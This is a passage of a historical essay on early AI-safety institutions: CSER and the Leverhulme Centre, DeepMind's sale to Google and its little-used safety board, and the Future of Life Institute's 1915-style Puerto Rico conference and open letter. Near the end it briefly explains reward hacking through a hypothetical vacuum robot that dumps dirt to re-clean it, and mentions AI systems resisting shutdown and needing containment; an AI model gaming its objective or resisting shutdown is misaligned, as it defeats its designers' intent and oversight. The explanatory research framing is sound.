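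*Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, which Ó hÉigeartaigh posted on LessWrong, advertised the centre's first research jobs. A reader observed that the three senior academics named in it were an economist, a conservation biologist and someone with a doctorate in geography. The reader wondered who would supervise a newcomer from any other field, and what job that person could get two years later. Price answered that most of the postdocs would publish in the journals of their home disciplines, which would spread awareness of the risks there, and would go on to careers in those disciplines. This protected the researchers' careers, but it also gave them a reason to choose topics that their home disciplines would recognise, whether or not those topics were the most important for human survival.

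CSER's team grew quickly once it had funding. In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016) counted one researcher in September 2015 and eight by August 2016. Shahar Avin, who came from Google, was classifying the ways a global catastrophe could happen. Bonnie Wintle worked on horizon scanning, Catherine Rhodes on biological risks, Julius Weitzdörfer on law, Simon Beard on population ethics and Adrian Currie on the culture of science. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left FHI and was now CSER's full-time executive director.

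### How much of it was about AI

Yang Liu was the only newly hired researcher with AI as a main subject. Liu worked with Price on decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and part of the job was to connect MIRI's research with academic philosophers. Two papers from the Templeton project, for example, are about whether someone who is still deliberating about an action can sensibly assign a probability to doing it. The question is an old one about people, but it also matters for AI, since a system that plans ahead has to predict a world that includes its own future choices.

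Ó hÉigeartaigh listed ten research areas in August 2016, of which two were about AI: this work, and a group just starting to discuss milestones in AI progress. He intended to do more on AI, and the priorities for the following year included technical safety research with Adrian Weller of Cambridge's machine learning group, AI policy, autonomous weapons and possibly the use of AI in cyberattacks. The 2012 public announcement, which opened with intelligent machines, therefore gave a misleading idea of how CSER's staff would spend their first year.

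CSER had published little by the end of 2016. In its August update, it mentioned one published paper, on horizon scanning, and promised others shortly, but in December there was still no research on its website. Several papers were in peer review. The small output isn't surprising for a group whose first postdoc had arrived fifteen months earlier, though donors who had followed it since 2012 had waited four years.

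CSER was better at bringing people together. It helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, and in 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute hosted a four-day workshop with it on policies for responsible AI development. AI safety researchers Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna gave talks or joined discussions in Cambridge. That autumn's programme included meetings on population ethics, climate risk and gene drives, which are genetic changes engineered to spread through a wild population. CSER also helped with a workshop on AI and the law at the main machine learning conference in December. It says that workshops it co-organised at the Vatican contributed to the Pope's 2015 encyclical on climate change, which, if true, was its greatest influence in these years.

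### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

On 3 December 2015 Cambridge announced a second centre, which would study only AI. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave £10 million (about $15 million) over ten years, more than Elon Musk had pledged that January. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Price had developed the proposal at CSER and CRASSH in response to the trust's call for "bold, disruptive thinking". CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) states that the new centre would be a separate institution from CSER. The new centre opened in October 2016.

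Price became its director, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who worked on machine learning, became deputy director. Three other universities took part, with Bostrom leading the work at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. The plan was to appoint about ten postdocs across the four universities, most of them from April 2017. CSER put the cost of each postdoc at £70,000 a year, so ten would use about £700,000 of the £1 million available annually.

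CSER already studied AI as a possible catastrophe, alongside diseases and climate change. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, wrote that the long-term safety of AI would be at the core of the new Leverhulme-funded centre's work, but that its remit would be broader than catastrophic risk and superintelligence. It would also study nearer problems such as autonomous weapons, different kinds of intelligence, and the opportunities AI might bring. A computer scientist who thought superintelligence was a distant fantasy could therefore join a project on drones or responsible development without endorsing Bostrom's argument. The risk is that such a centre could drift towards whatever most of its members find comfortable, leaving superintelligence as a minor topic.

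He also had a practical reason, which was that ten years of funding would make the field one in which able people "can be expected to have lasting careers". This was a much better answer to the LessWrong reader's question about what a postdoc does next than CSER's three-year grant could offer. One of the first Cambridge posts was in technical AI safety, which CSER had hardly begun to work on.

### What the university gave, and what it cost

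The Leverhulme grant is the best evidence that Cambridge's standing was useful. CSER had received at most a few hundred thousand pounds when its staff began work on the proposal, and it is hard to imagine the trust giving £10 million to three individuals without a university. Cambridge's name also helped CSER gain access to government and attract advisers such as Hawking, who gave the subject respectability. Some of this was due to the founders and would have happened elsewhere, because Price and Rees were eminent before CSER existed.

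Cambridge also offered independence from the companies building AI. Neither Templeton nor Leverhulme was developing it, and Tallinn, who had invested in AI companies, was a small donor by comparison once the foundations' grants began. But academic funders also influenced what researchers worked on. Beckstead noted that at FHI only Bostrom and Daniel Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, while institutional funders put substantial constraints on the others. In Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that the first successful grants leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, partly because the centre's leaders had built their reputations in those fields. Most of the grants also did not allow the centre to hire managers or fundraisers, so it was short of people who could win more funding, even though its overall funding was due to run out in September 2018.

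Almost three years passed between CSER's announcement and its first postdoc. The Future of Life Institute, founded in March 2014 and free to spend donors' money as it liked, had held a conference, run a grant competition and named the winners before CSER had a researcher at work. The delay hardly mattered if AGI was decades away, as most people assumed, but on Legg's forecast of 2028 it took up nearly a fifth of the time left before AGI.

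Criticism of CSER for doing too little technical AI work is only partly fair, because it had promised to study every kind of existential risk. Someone who thinks engineered pandemics are as dangerous as AI will consider one AI specialist in a team of eight about right. But the shortage meant that Cambridge contributed little in these years to working out how to build a machine that does what people want. It instead made the subject respectable and got a ten-year centre funded.

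### Cambridge in 2025 and 2026

CSER secured funding for 2019 to 2024. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge funder, with matching money from private donors and foundations, and described this as the end of the centre's "start-up" phase. Rhodes became executive director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh took over an AI programme run jointly with the Leverhulme Centre. In 2018 CSER published a report with companies and security think tanks on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* credits the centre with making governments and AI businesses pay more attention to existential risk. This is plausible, but the university is not a neutral source on its own centre.

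Since 2023 CSER and the Leverhulme Centre have both belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. A $1 million grant from the Future of Life Institute helped CSER create a five-year director's post, which the historian Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023. CSER still works on AI, biological and environmental dangers, and on how to manage extreme technological risks. CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a directory entry online in August 2026, names researchers in fields including health security. The entry seems partly out of date because it lists the 2015 Templeton project as current. The Leverhulme Centre's ten years, counted from its opening, ended in October 2026.

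## The sale of DeepMind to Google and its safety board

DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010, had rich backers almost from the start, whereas CSER's founders had very little money. Within three years, two of the largest internet companies wanted to buy DeepMind. The founders sold it to Google in January 2014 on the conditions that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that a safety board oversee its AGI. Only one meeting of the board has been reported. The founders then spent years trying, unsuccessfully, to get DeepMind a more independent legal position.

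Most of this happened in private. The most detailed account is journalist Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026). Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The book therefore relies heavily on Hassabis's memories, and Google's executives might well describe some events differently. Newspaper and magazine reporting provides a partial check on the book.

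### The first investors

Few investors took AGI seriously in 2010, so Hassabis looked for money among people who did. That August he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute ran and Peter Thiel funded. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, that Hassabis gave the talk mainly to get a minute with Thiel.

*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), describes how Hassabis got Thiel's investment. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. Hassabis had once been the second-best chess player in the world under 14, and he knew that Thiel loved the game, so he talked about bishops and knights instead of money. Thiel invited the founders back the next day, and he and his firm agreed to invest £1.4 million. Hodson puts the total raised at £2 million,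 which must cover only the first round, because the news site Re/code reported in 2014 that DeepMind had raised over $50 million.

Yudkowsky's institute existed to prevent dangerous AI, but it had helped to start DeepMind, whose purpose was to build AGI. DeepMind's founders saw no contradiction, because they believed that people who understood the risks should be the ones to build it. Suleyman later said that the goal was to reduce the harms, not to stop the technology.

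Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded CSER, also invested early and advised the company. The Guardian, which interviewed him about DeepMind in early 2017, did not report how much he invested. Elon Musk invested about two years after Thiel. He had shown Hassabis around SpaceX, his rocket company, and explained over lunch that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested to be closer to the technology. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk puts the amount at $5 million. The investment let Musk follow the work closely but gave him no power to stop a sale.

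### Why the founders sold

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Metz and colleagues trace his decision to sell to an auction in late 2012. Geoffrey Hinton and two students, who had built the network that won the ImageNet contest, invited companies to bid to hire all three. DeepMind took part but soon dropped out. Google won with a bid of $44 million, nearly $15 million a person. Hassabis concluded that he could not compete with companies that paid such prices for researchers, and that he had to sell.

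Hodson makes the sale look less forced. DeepMind had plenty of cash, and Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. The two accounts are compatible if DeepMind could have continued at its existing size but not matched Google's salaries or computing power. In that case, Hassabis sold to make faster progress and could have turned down a buyer who rejected his terms.

Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but would not agree to their conditions. Tallinn, who said he was not privy to the negotiations, told the Guardian that Google's offer was not the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. The founders seem to have given up money for the board, so they probably did not want it only for show.

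Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had seen DeepMind's program play Atari games, and led the purchase himself, according to Silicon Republic's *Google acquires AI start-up DeepMind Technologies for US$500m* (2014). Google confirmed the deal but not the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence startup DeepMind for $500 million* cites two early figures, $400 million from Re/code and more than $500 million from The Information. Hodson later gave the price as $600 million, and Metz and colleagues as $650 million. The Guardian reported £400 million, then about $660 million, so the higher figures are probably closer to the true price, and Re/code may have mistaken pounds for dollars.

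Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, which had about 50 employees. That was about $13 million per employee, not far below the rate for Hinton's group. Hodson reports that Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000 per cent return.

### What Google promised

The board became public through a leak on the day of the sale, when Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported for The Information that Google had agreed to set one up. Outsiders did not know what it would do. Popular Science, in *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, asked what this condition of the sale meant and answered, "No idea." The ethicists Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what had worried DeepMind enough to insist on a board. They pointed out that Google had bought seven robotics companies the month before, including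 Boston Dynamics, which held American military contracts.

Hassabis confirmed the conditions in later interviews. Android Authority reported him as saying DeepMind had made an internal ethics committee a condition of the sale, and that the company would not allow weapons or military uses. In an interview quoted by 9to5Google, he said people at Google needed to be aware of the possible downsides of advanced AI. "We're still playing Atari games currently," he said, laughing, but added that DeepMind was "on the first rungs". The interviewer took the board as a strong sign that Hassabis expected rapid progress.

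The contract behind the promise remained secret until Hodson described it in 2019. Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. One anonymous source told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control. Another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, so the claim about its legal force depends on one anonymous source.

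Even on that person's account, the agreement had a gap, because it covered AGI and there is no accepted test for when a system counts as AGI. Until somebody decided that a system qualified, Google could apparently use DeepMind's discoveries much like anything else it owned, apart from the military ban. By the time the board's main power took effect, Google might have spent years building its business on systems only slightly less capable than AGI.

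### The meeting at SpaceX

The board met on 14 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), ABS News Service's reprint of the longer text of the New York Times article, gives the fullest description of the meeting. Page came with his co-founder Sergey Brin and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt. The other guests included LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studied existential risk. Musk and Page had quarrelled about AI weeks earlier.

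DeepMind's founders reported that they were pushing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a presentation titled "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that disinformation would surge and that the public would blame Google when machines took people's jobs. He argued that Google would have to share its wealth with millions of unemployed people through a universal basic income. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

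The board was created to oversee AGI but, oddly, spent its only meeting on jobs and disinformation, according to the reporting. Those present may also have discussed how to control superintelligence, since the account relies on what a few people remembered eight years later. But nobody has reported a decision. The founders had not brought a specific system, or a proposed use of one, for the board to approve or block, and a general argument about the future of work gave it nothing to decide. The three people who could have committed Google to anything did not think there was much of a problem.

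Musk was angry at having lost DeepMind to Google and convinced that Page's optimism was wrong, and he concluded that he needed his own laboratory. In December, he and Hoffman were among the backers of OpenAI. He still worried about DeepMind. In a February 2016 email, made public during his lawsuit against OpenAI, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won.

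At a press conference about AlphaGo in January 2016, the Guardian asked Hassabis whether he would say anything about the board. He replied that DeepMind had convened it and that it was "progressing very well". He said its purpose so far was mostly to educate its members, and that nothing had happened that was worth announcing. By then, at least two of the people at the SpaceX meeting were supporting a competitor. According to Metz and colleagues, the board never had a second meeting.

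### A board without names

In the spring of 2016 Hassabis described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and said he would probably disclose their names "shortly". When the Guardian returned to the subject in early 2017, three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to say who was on the board, what they discussed or whether they had officially met. A spokesperson said experts from outside AI needed a lot of time to learn the state of the art.

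This is hard to reconcile with a board that met only once, unless there were two bodies. The Ethics Board in Hodson's contract, with the founders as members, may have continued to exist on paper after the group of outsiders at SpaceX stopped meeting. In that case, DeepMind could truthfully say that it had a board, though nobody outside could tell whether the board did anything.

Nick Bostrom defended the silence, telling the Guardian that the board was meant for long-term issues, so doing the job well mattered more than doing it quickly. He added that he knew of no other small company that had obtained such a mechanism from a large buyer. This is a fair argument for delay, but it doesn't explain why the members' names had to be secret. Lucid.AI, a start-up in Texas, had published the names of its six ethics advisers. DeepMind set up a separate review panel for its health work, named the members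 and let them speak freely in public.

### Project Mario

Four days before the SpaceX meeting, Google had announced Alphabet, a new parent company that would own Google and a collection of separate businesses. While journalists were asking about the safety board, DeepMind's founders were negotiating for a stronger arrangement, in which DeepMind would become a semi-independent company within Alphabet, with the parent's funding and a board of its own. Mallaby describes these talks, which were called Project Mario.

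The proposed board had nine seats, three each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members. If everyone voted and each company's members voted together, either company would have needed at least two independent members to reach a five-vote majority against the other. Alphabet would have had considerable influence but could not have decided matters alone, and DeepMind's founders would also have had to justify themselves to outsiders. Much would have depended on who picked the independent members and which decisions had to go to the board.

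By the summer of 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a short outline of a deal written before the full contract and usually not binding on the main points. The plan was reversed in November, and DeepMind did not become the company that the term sheet had outlined.

An earlier Wall Street Journal article, published in May 2021 and excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, supports the general story. It reported that DeepMind's managers had negotiated for years for an independent legal structure. One of their ideas was a structure that non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Metz and colleagues date the founders' attempt to break away to 2017, after the reversal that Mallaby describes. Both dates can be right if the talks continued on and off for years, as the Journal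 reported. The detail of the nine-seat board comes from Mallaby.

After the reversal, the founders kept negotiating. Google responded in 2017 by raising pay and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. In April 2021 Hassabis told employees on a video call that the negotiations were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The founders had proposed a board on which DeepMind's owner held a third of the seats.

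### Why the arrangement failed

Google was DeepMind's only shareholder. Under English company law, whoever holds most of the voting shares can ordinarily dismiss a company's directors, so even a nine-seat board would have needed special legal protection against Alphabet. When the sale became public, people who followed AI risk asked whether DeepMind could take back its technology if Google sidelined the ethics board. Hodson mentions no such right in describing the Review Agreement. A contract can limit an owner only if someone is able and willing to enforce it. If Google had broken the agreement, DeepMind's managers would have had to take legal action against the company that employed them, funded their research and controlled much of their personal wealth.

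DeepMind also depended on Alphabet's money. Hodson reports that in 2017 it spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million. At that rate, its losses would add up to the reported purchase price about every seventeen months. The founders could threaten to leave, and Hodson thought that the researchers' loyalty to Hassabis gave him real power, since Google would not want them to go to Facebook or Apple. Google's pay rises in 2017 suggest that it took the threat seriously. But they also made leaving more expensive, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment from the sale.

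The overseers' rival interests help explain why the first board ended so quickly. Very few people in 2015 both understood the case for worrying about AGI and had enough standing to challenge Google, and some of them wanted to build AGI themselves. DeepMind could hardly brief Musk on its plans once he was paying for a competitor. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Ord had no AI company and DeepMind could have found others like him. Alphabet could still have signed the Project Mario agreement after Musk left, with different people in the independent seats.

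DeepMind's success made Alphabet less likely to give up control. When Google promised oversight in January 2014, the technology to be overseen did not exist, and DeepMind was known for software that played old video games. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. That year DeepMind also announced that its algorithms had cut the energy needed to cool Google's data centres by 40 per cent, although some insiders told Hodson that such claims were exaggerated. Google had given up almost nothing by making the promise, but keeping it would now have meant giving up control of one of the best AI laboratories in the world. Google's leaders may also have sincerely believed that they would look after the technology as well as any independent board could.

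The health panel had much of what the safety board lacked. Its members were public, it first met in June 2016, and it planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Mike Bracken nevertheless resigned from it in December 2017, worried that it was window-dressing. According to Hodson, Bracken had asked Suleyman to give the members powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that its freedom to speak openly made it a more radical form of oversight than Bracken had expected. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the health team, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. The panel could criticise DeepMind openly but could not stop Google from reorganising the company.

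Google's ownership of DeepMind therefore looks like the main reason the safety board failed. Better members and regular meetings would have made the board more useful, and publicity would have made it more embarrassing to ignore, but Google could still have ignored it. The founders bargained hardest in 2013, when they could still refuse to sell, but they left the details of oversight until after the sale, when they no longer had that power.

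### The freedom DeepMind did get

The sale can also be judged more favourably. DeepMind stayed in London and chose its own research for years. Sifted describes it as largely independent until 2023, with Google's money and computers and the freedom to work on robotics, safety and protein folding. In 2019 Hodson found that Google had not interfered much so far. The protein work produced AlphaFold, for which Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of a Nobel prize in 2024. It is hard to imagine a games company paying for all that, and few parent companies would have tolerated such losses for so long.

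DeepMind also used some of this freedom to hire people to work on AI safety. One view is that the founders got the best deal on offer, because DeepMind might have done less of that work if Facebook had bought it without conditions, and might have run out of money or fallen behind if it had stayed independent.

That seems right about the research. But the safety board was supposed to decide how the owner used the results, which is different from choosing what to study. The freedom to choose also depended on Google's continuing goodwill. In April 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had alarmed it, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*). Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory had since become more tightly organised around improving and selling Gemini, Google's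 family of AI models, and some researchers thought this was displacing open-ended science.

### The two conditions in 2026

Google's general policy on weapons changed first. According to The Next Web, Google removed the passage ruling out work on weapons and surveillance from its 2018 principles in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that Google agreed in late April 2026 to let the American defence department use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter of protest that week. In Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, one DeepMind researcher said senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands.

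Since the merger, DeepMind has been the part of Google that develops Gemini, so little of what the founders wanted would survive if Google argued that its 2014 promise covered only the technology of a small London company and not Gemini. The safety researcher Alex Turner resigned after campaigning against the deal from inside the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner accuses powerful people and institutions of failing to keep their ethical promises under pressure, and objects to building such a technology on personal trust. A research engineer, Sofia Liguori, also left in October over military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

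The founders' personal influence has shrunk as well. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs DeepMind day to day, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In a message to staff, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand". The agreement he signed before the sale was meant for that situation. Several engineers told Nolan, for *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), that they feared the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

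## The Future of Life Institute, the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a charity less than a year old, hosted a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss where AI was heading. DeepMind's three founders attended with about 75 other people, seven months before the only reported meeting of the company's safety board. The conference led to an open letter supporting research on making AI reliable and useful, signed by people who disagreed sharply about superintelligence. A longer document attached to the letter listed the problems that needed work.

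Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the institute with his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychology researcher; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist; and Jaan Tallinn, who had already helped found CSER. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March 2014. However, The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, an excerpt from a Washington Post article, describes 33 people meeting at Tegmark's home in April and deciding to form it.

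The institute launched publicly on 24 May in an MIT lecture hall. The programme in *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists the actor Alan Alda as chair of a discussion of genetics, jobs, autonomous weapons and long-term AI. Like CSER, the institute at first covered more than AI. It had no paid staff, so it could start with little money. Tallinn paid for its first large project, the Puerto Rico conference. It has also had many smaller donors. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* reports 1,500 donations between the institute's founding and December 2022.

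### Why the institute went to the researchers

The founders had already tried appealing to the public. Tegmark organised the article that he, Hawking, Russell and Wilczek published in May 2014, which CNBC reported, according to The Week, as "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking." The article drew plenty of attention, but that could not solve the technical problems. None of the five founders was an established AI researcher, and most established AI researchers had shown little interest in the subject.

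In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California to consider where their work might lead. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), most of them doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and preferred to spend time on nearer problems. They also worried that the meeting might cause unfounded alarm. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who helped to run it, remembered the attitude as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen".

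Part of the trouble was that much of the urgency came from transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Bostrom told the magazine that academics feared being lumped in with cranks. A new charity that kept producing frightening headlines would probably have confirmed their suspicions, but a private meeting organised by the researchers' own colleagues would not. The institute was planning one by the summer of 2014, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and it told the press nothing.

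### Four days in San Juan

The conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the organising committee, including Tegmark, Russell, Selman, Horvitz, Google's research director Peter Norvig and all three founders of DeepMind. Nobody from FHI or MIRI was on the committee.

The organisers let in no journalists and applied the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. They also promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission, though many speakers later allowed them to publish slides. An engineer from Google could therefore take superintelligence seriously, or make fun of it, without fear of being quoted in the press. These rules also make the discussions harder for historians to study, because most of the evidence comes from participants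 who chose to talk about them afterwards, and those participants tended to be pleased with the conference.

The institute's group photograph names 79 people. At least ten worked for Google, counting DeepMind, including engineers and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker. About a dozen came from FHI, MIRI and CSER. The others included senior professors of AI, economists, lawyers, investors and a few students, according to the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Two of the students, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau later helped write the main technical safety papers of 2016. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning, are not in the photograph, but all three signed the letter.

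On Saturday morning, four speakers reviewed AI and the law, AI and the economy, how to create human-level AI, and the long-term future. The afternoon session was about jobs. Sunday morning's session covered whether and when anyone would create human-level AI, with talks by Hassabis, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. Discussion of what such a machine would do, and whether it would have goals, came at four o'clock that afternoon. After lunch on both days, participants had more than two hours for free time and small-group discussion on the beach.

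The four o'clock session on Sunday was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk gave talks, and then Shane Legg, the roboticist Murray Shanahan, Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky joined them for a panel. The participants were to discuss whether anyone could contain a superintelligent machine or make it friendly, and what people could do now to improve the odds. The conference ended after a discussion of law and ethics on Monday morning.

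The participants spent two days arguing about easier subjects and eating together before they reached the most divisive one, superintelligence. Tegmark thought this worked. He told The New Yorker that somebody had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but that by Bostrom's session people were ready to listen to each other. The session's line-up was less balanced than its title suggested. Six of the eight people in it (Legg, Vinge, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk) had warned about superintelligence or predicted it, and Selman was the only clear sceptic.

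Nate Soares of MIRI had expected to spend the conference answering objections, but in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) he reported finding "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead", and called the conference the turning point for the field. He was writing to donors the day before a fundraiser, so he had good reason to sound excited. A week after the conference, Selman told Popular Science that a takeover by AI was "not that big of a worry for us". Both could be right, since people who agree that there are many challenges may still disagree about which ones matter. But Selman's later actions suggest that the change Soares described was real. By July he and Russell had both become research advisers to MIRI, which existed because of concern about such a takeover.

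### What the letter asked for

Participants saw the letter in Puerto Rico, according to the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), and over 70 people had signed it when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) page gives the text, which is four paragraphs long. The letter begins with recent progress in areas such as speech recognition and driverless cars, which was attracting more investment. The signatories then recommend more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They end by saying that this research is important and timely, and that it can start today.

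The open letter describes an end to disease and poverty as a possible benefit, but its closest thing to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The words "superintelligence", "extinction" and "risk" do not appear. The letter gives no date for human-level AI, proposes no law or limit on research, and does not specify who should do the work or pay for it.

People with very different views could sign the letter because they could all agree, without giving anything up, that AI systems should do what people want. A driverless car company wanted its cars to stop for pedestrians, and Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence that would not kill everyone. The letter also described the attached document as a set of examples, so someone could sign while thinking that half of the examples were a waste of time.

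The letter's early signatories included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk, Hawking, Selman and LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, also signed, although he had dismissed dystopian visions of AI as a "Frankenstein complex". So did the presidents of the AAAI and of the field's main international conference, and Jen-Hsun Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* soon reported more than 1,000 signatories. There were nearly 7,000 when AI Magazine, the AAAI's journal, printed the letter that winter, and the institute's page now shows 11,251.

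Few AI researchers would oppose making AI do what people want, so a signature revealed little about what the signatory feared. The letter was more useful as protection for students who wanted to work on AI safety. In 2014 such a student risked looking like a crank to a supervisor, but a year later the student could point to a list of signatories that probably included somebody the supervisor admired.

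### The research priorities

The document attached to the letter had the same title. János Kramár and Richard Mallah of the institute contributed much of the first draft, and people at the conference commented on it. The final version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), appeared in *AI Magazine*.

The short-term priorities begin with economics. Russell and colleagues propose forecasting which jobs machines will take over, and in what order. They also want to find out what helps people flourish without work, and suggest studying groups that have not needed jobs, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of present-day Qatar. On law, they ask who should be liable for accidents involving driverless cars. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, the manufacturers might still face 20,000 lawsuits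 over the remaining deaths.

The computer science comes under four headings, which Russell and colleagues use for both the short and the long term.

| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Prove that an operating system matches its specification | Prove that a system stays safe after rewriting itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Tell a cleaning robot what "clean" means | Have a system learn what people value by watching them |
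| Security | Can outsiders tamper with it? | Use machine learning to detect intruders | Build a container for an AI that might be dangerous |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Hand a self-driving car back to its driver | Design a system that doesn't resist being switched off |

Verification and validity are easy to confuse. Verifying a system means proving a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified system can still do harm if the assumptions are false in the real world, or if the designers chose the wrong requirements. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second danger with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Researchers now call this reward hacking, which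 means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The designers should have required a clean floor. A proof cannot reveal this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to compare the requirement with.

The long-term problem under verification concerns an AI system that will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe. The successor will also act on what it can prove, using the same rules of proof, so the first system must show that those rules never lead to a false conclusion. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the system can't prove its successor safe in the obvious way. MIRI had been working on this problem. It matters less for today's leading AI systems, which learn from data and do not choose their actions by proving theorems.

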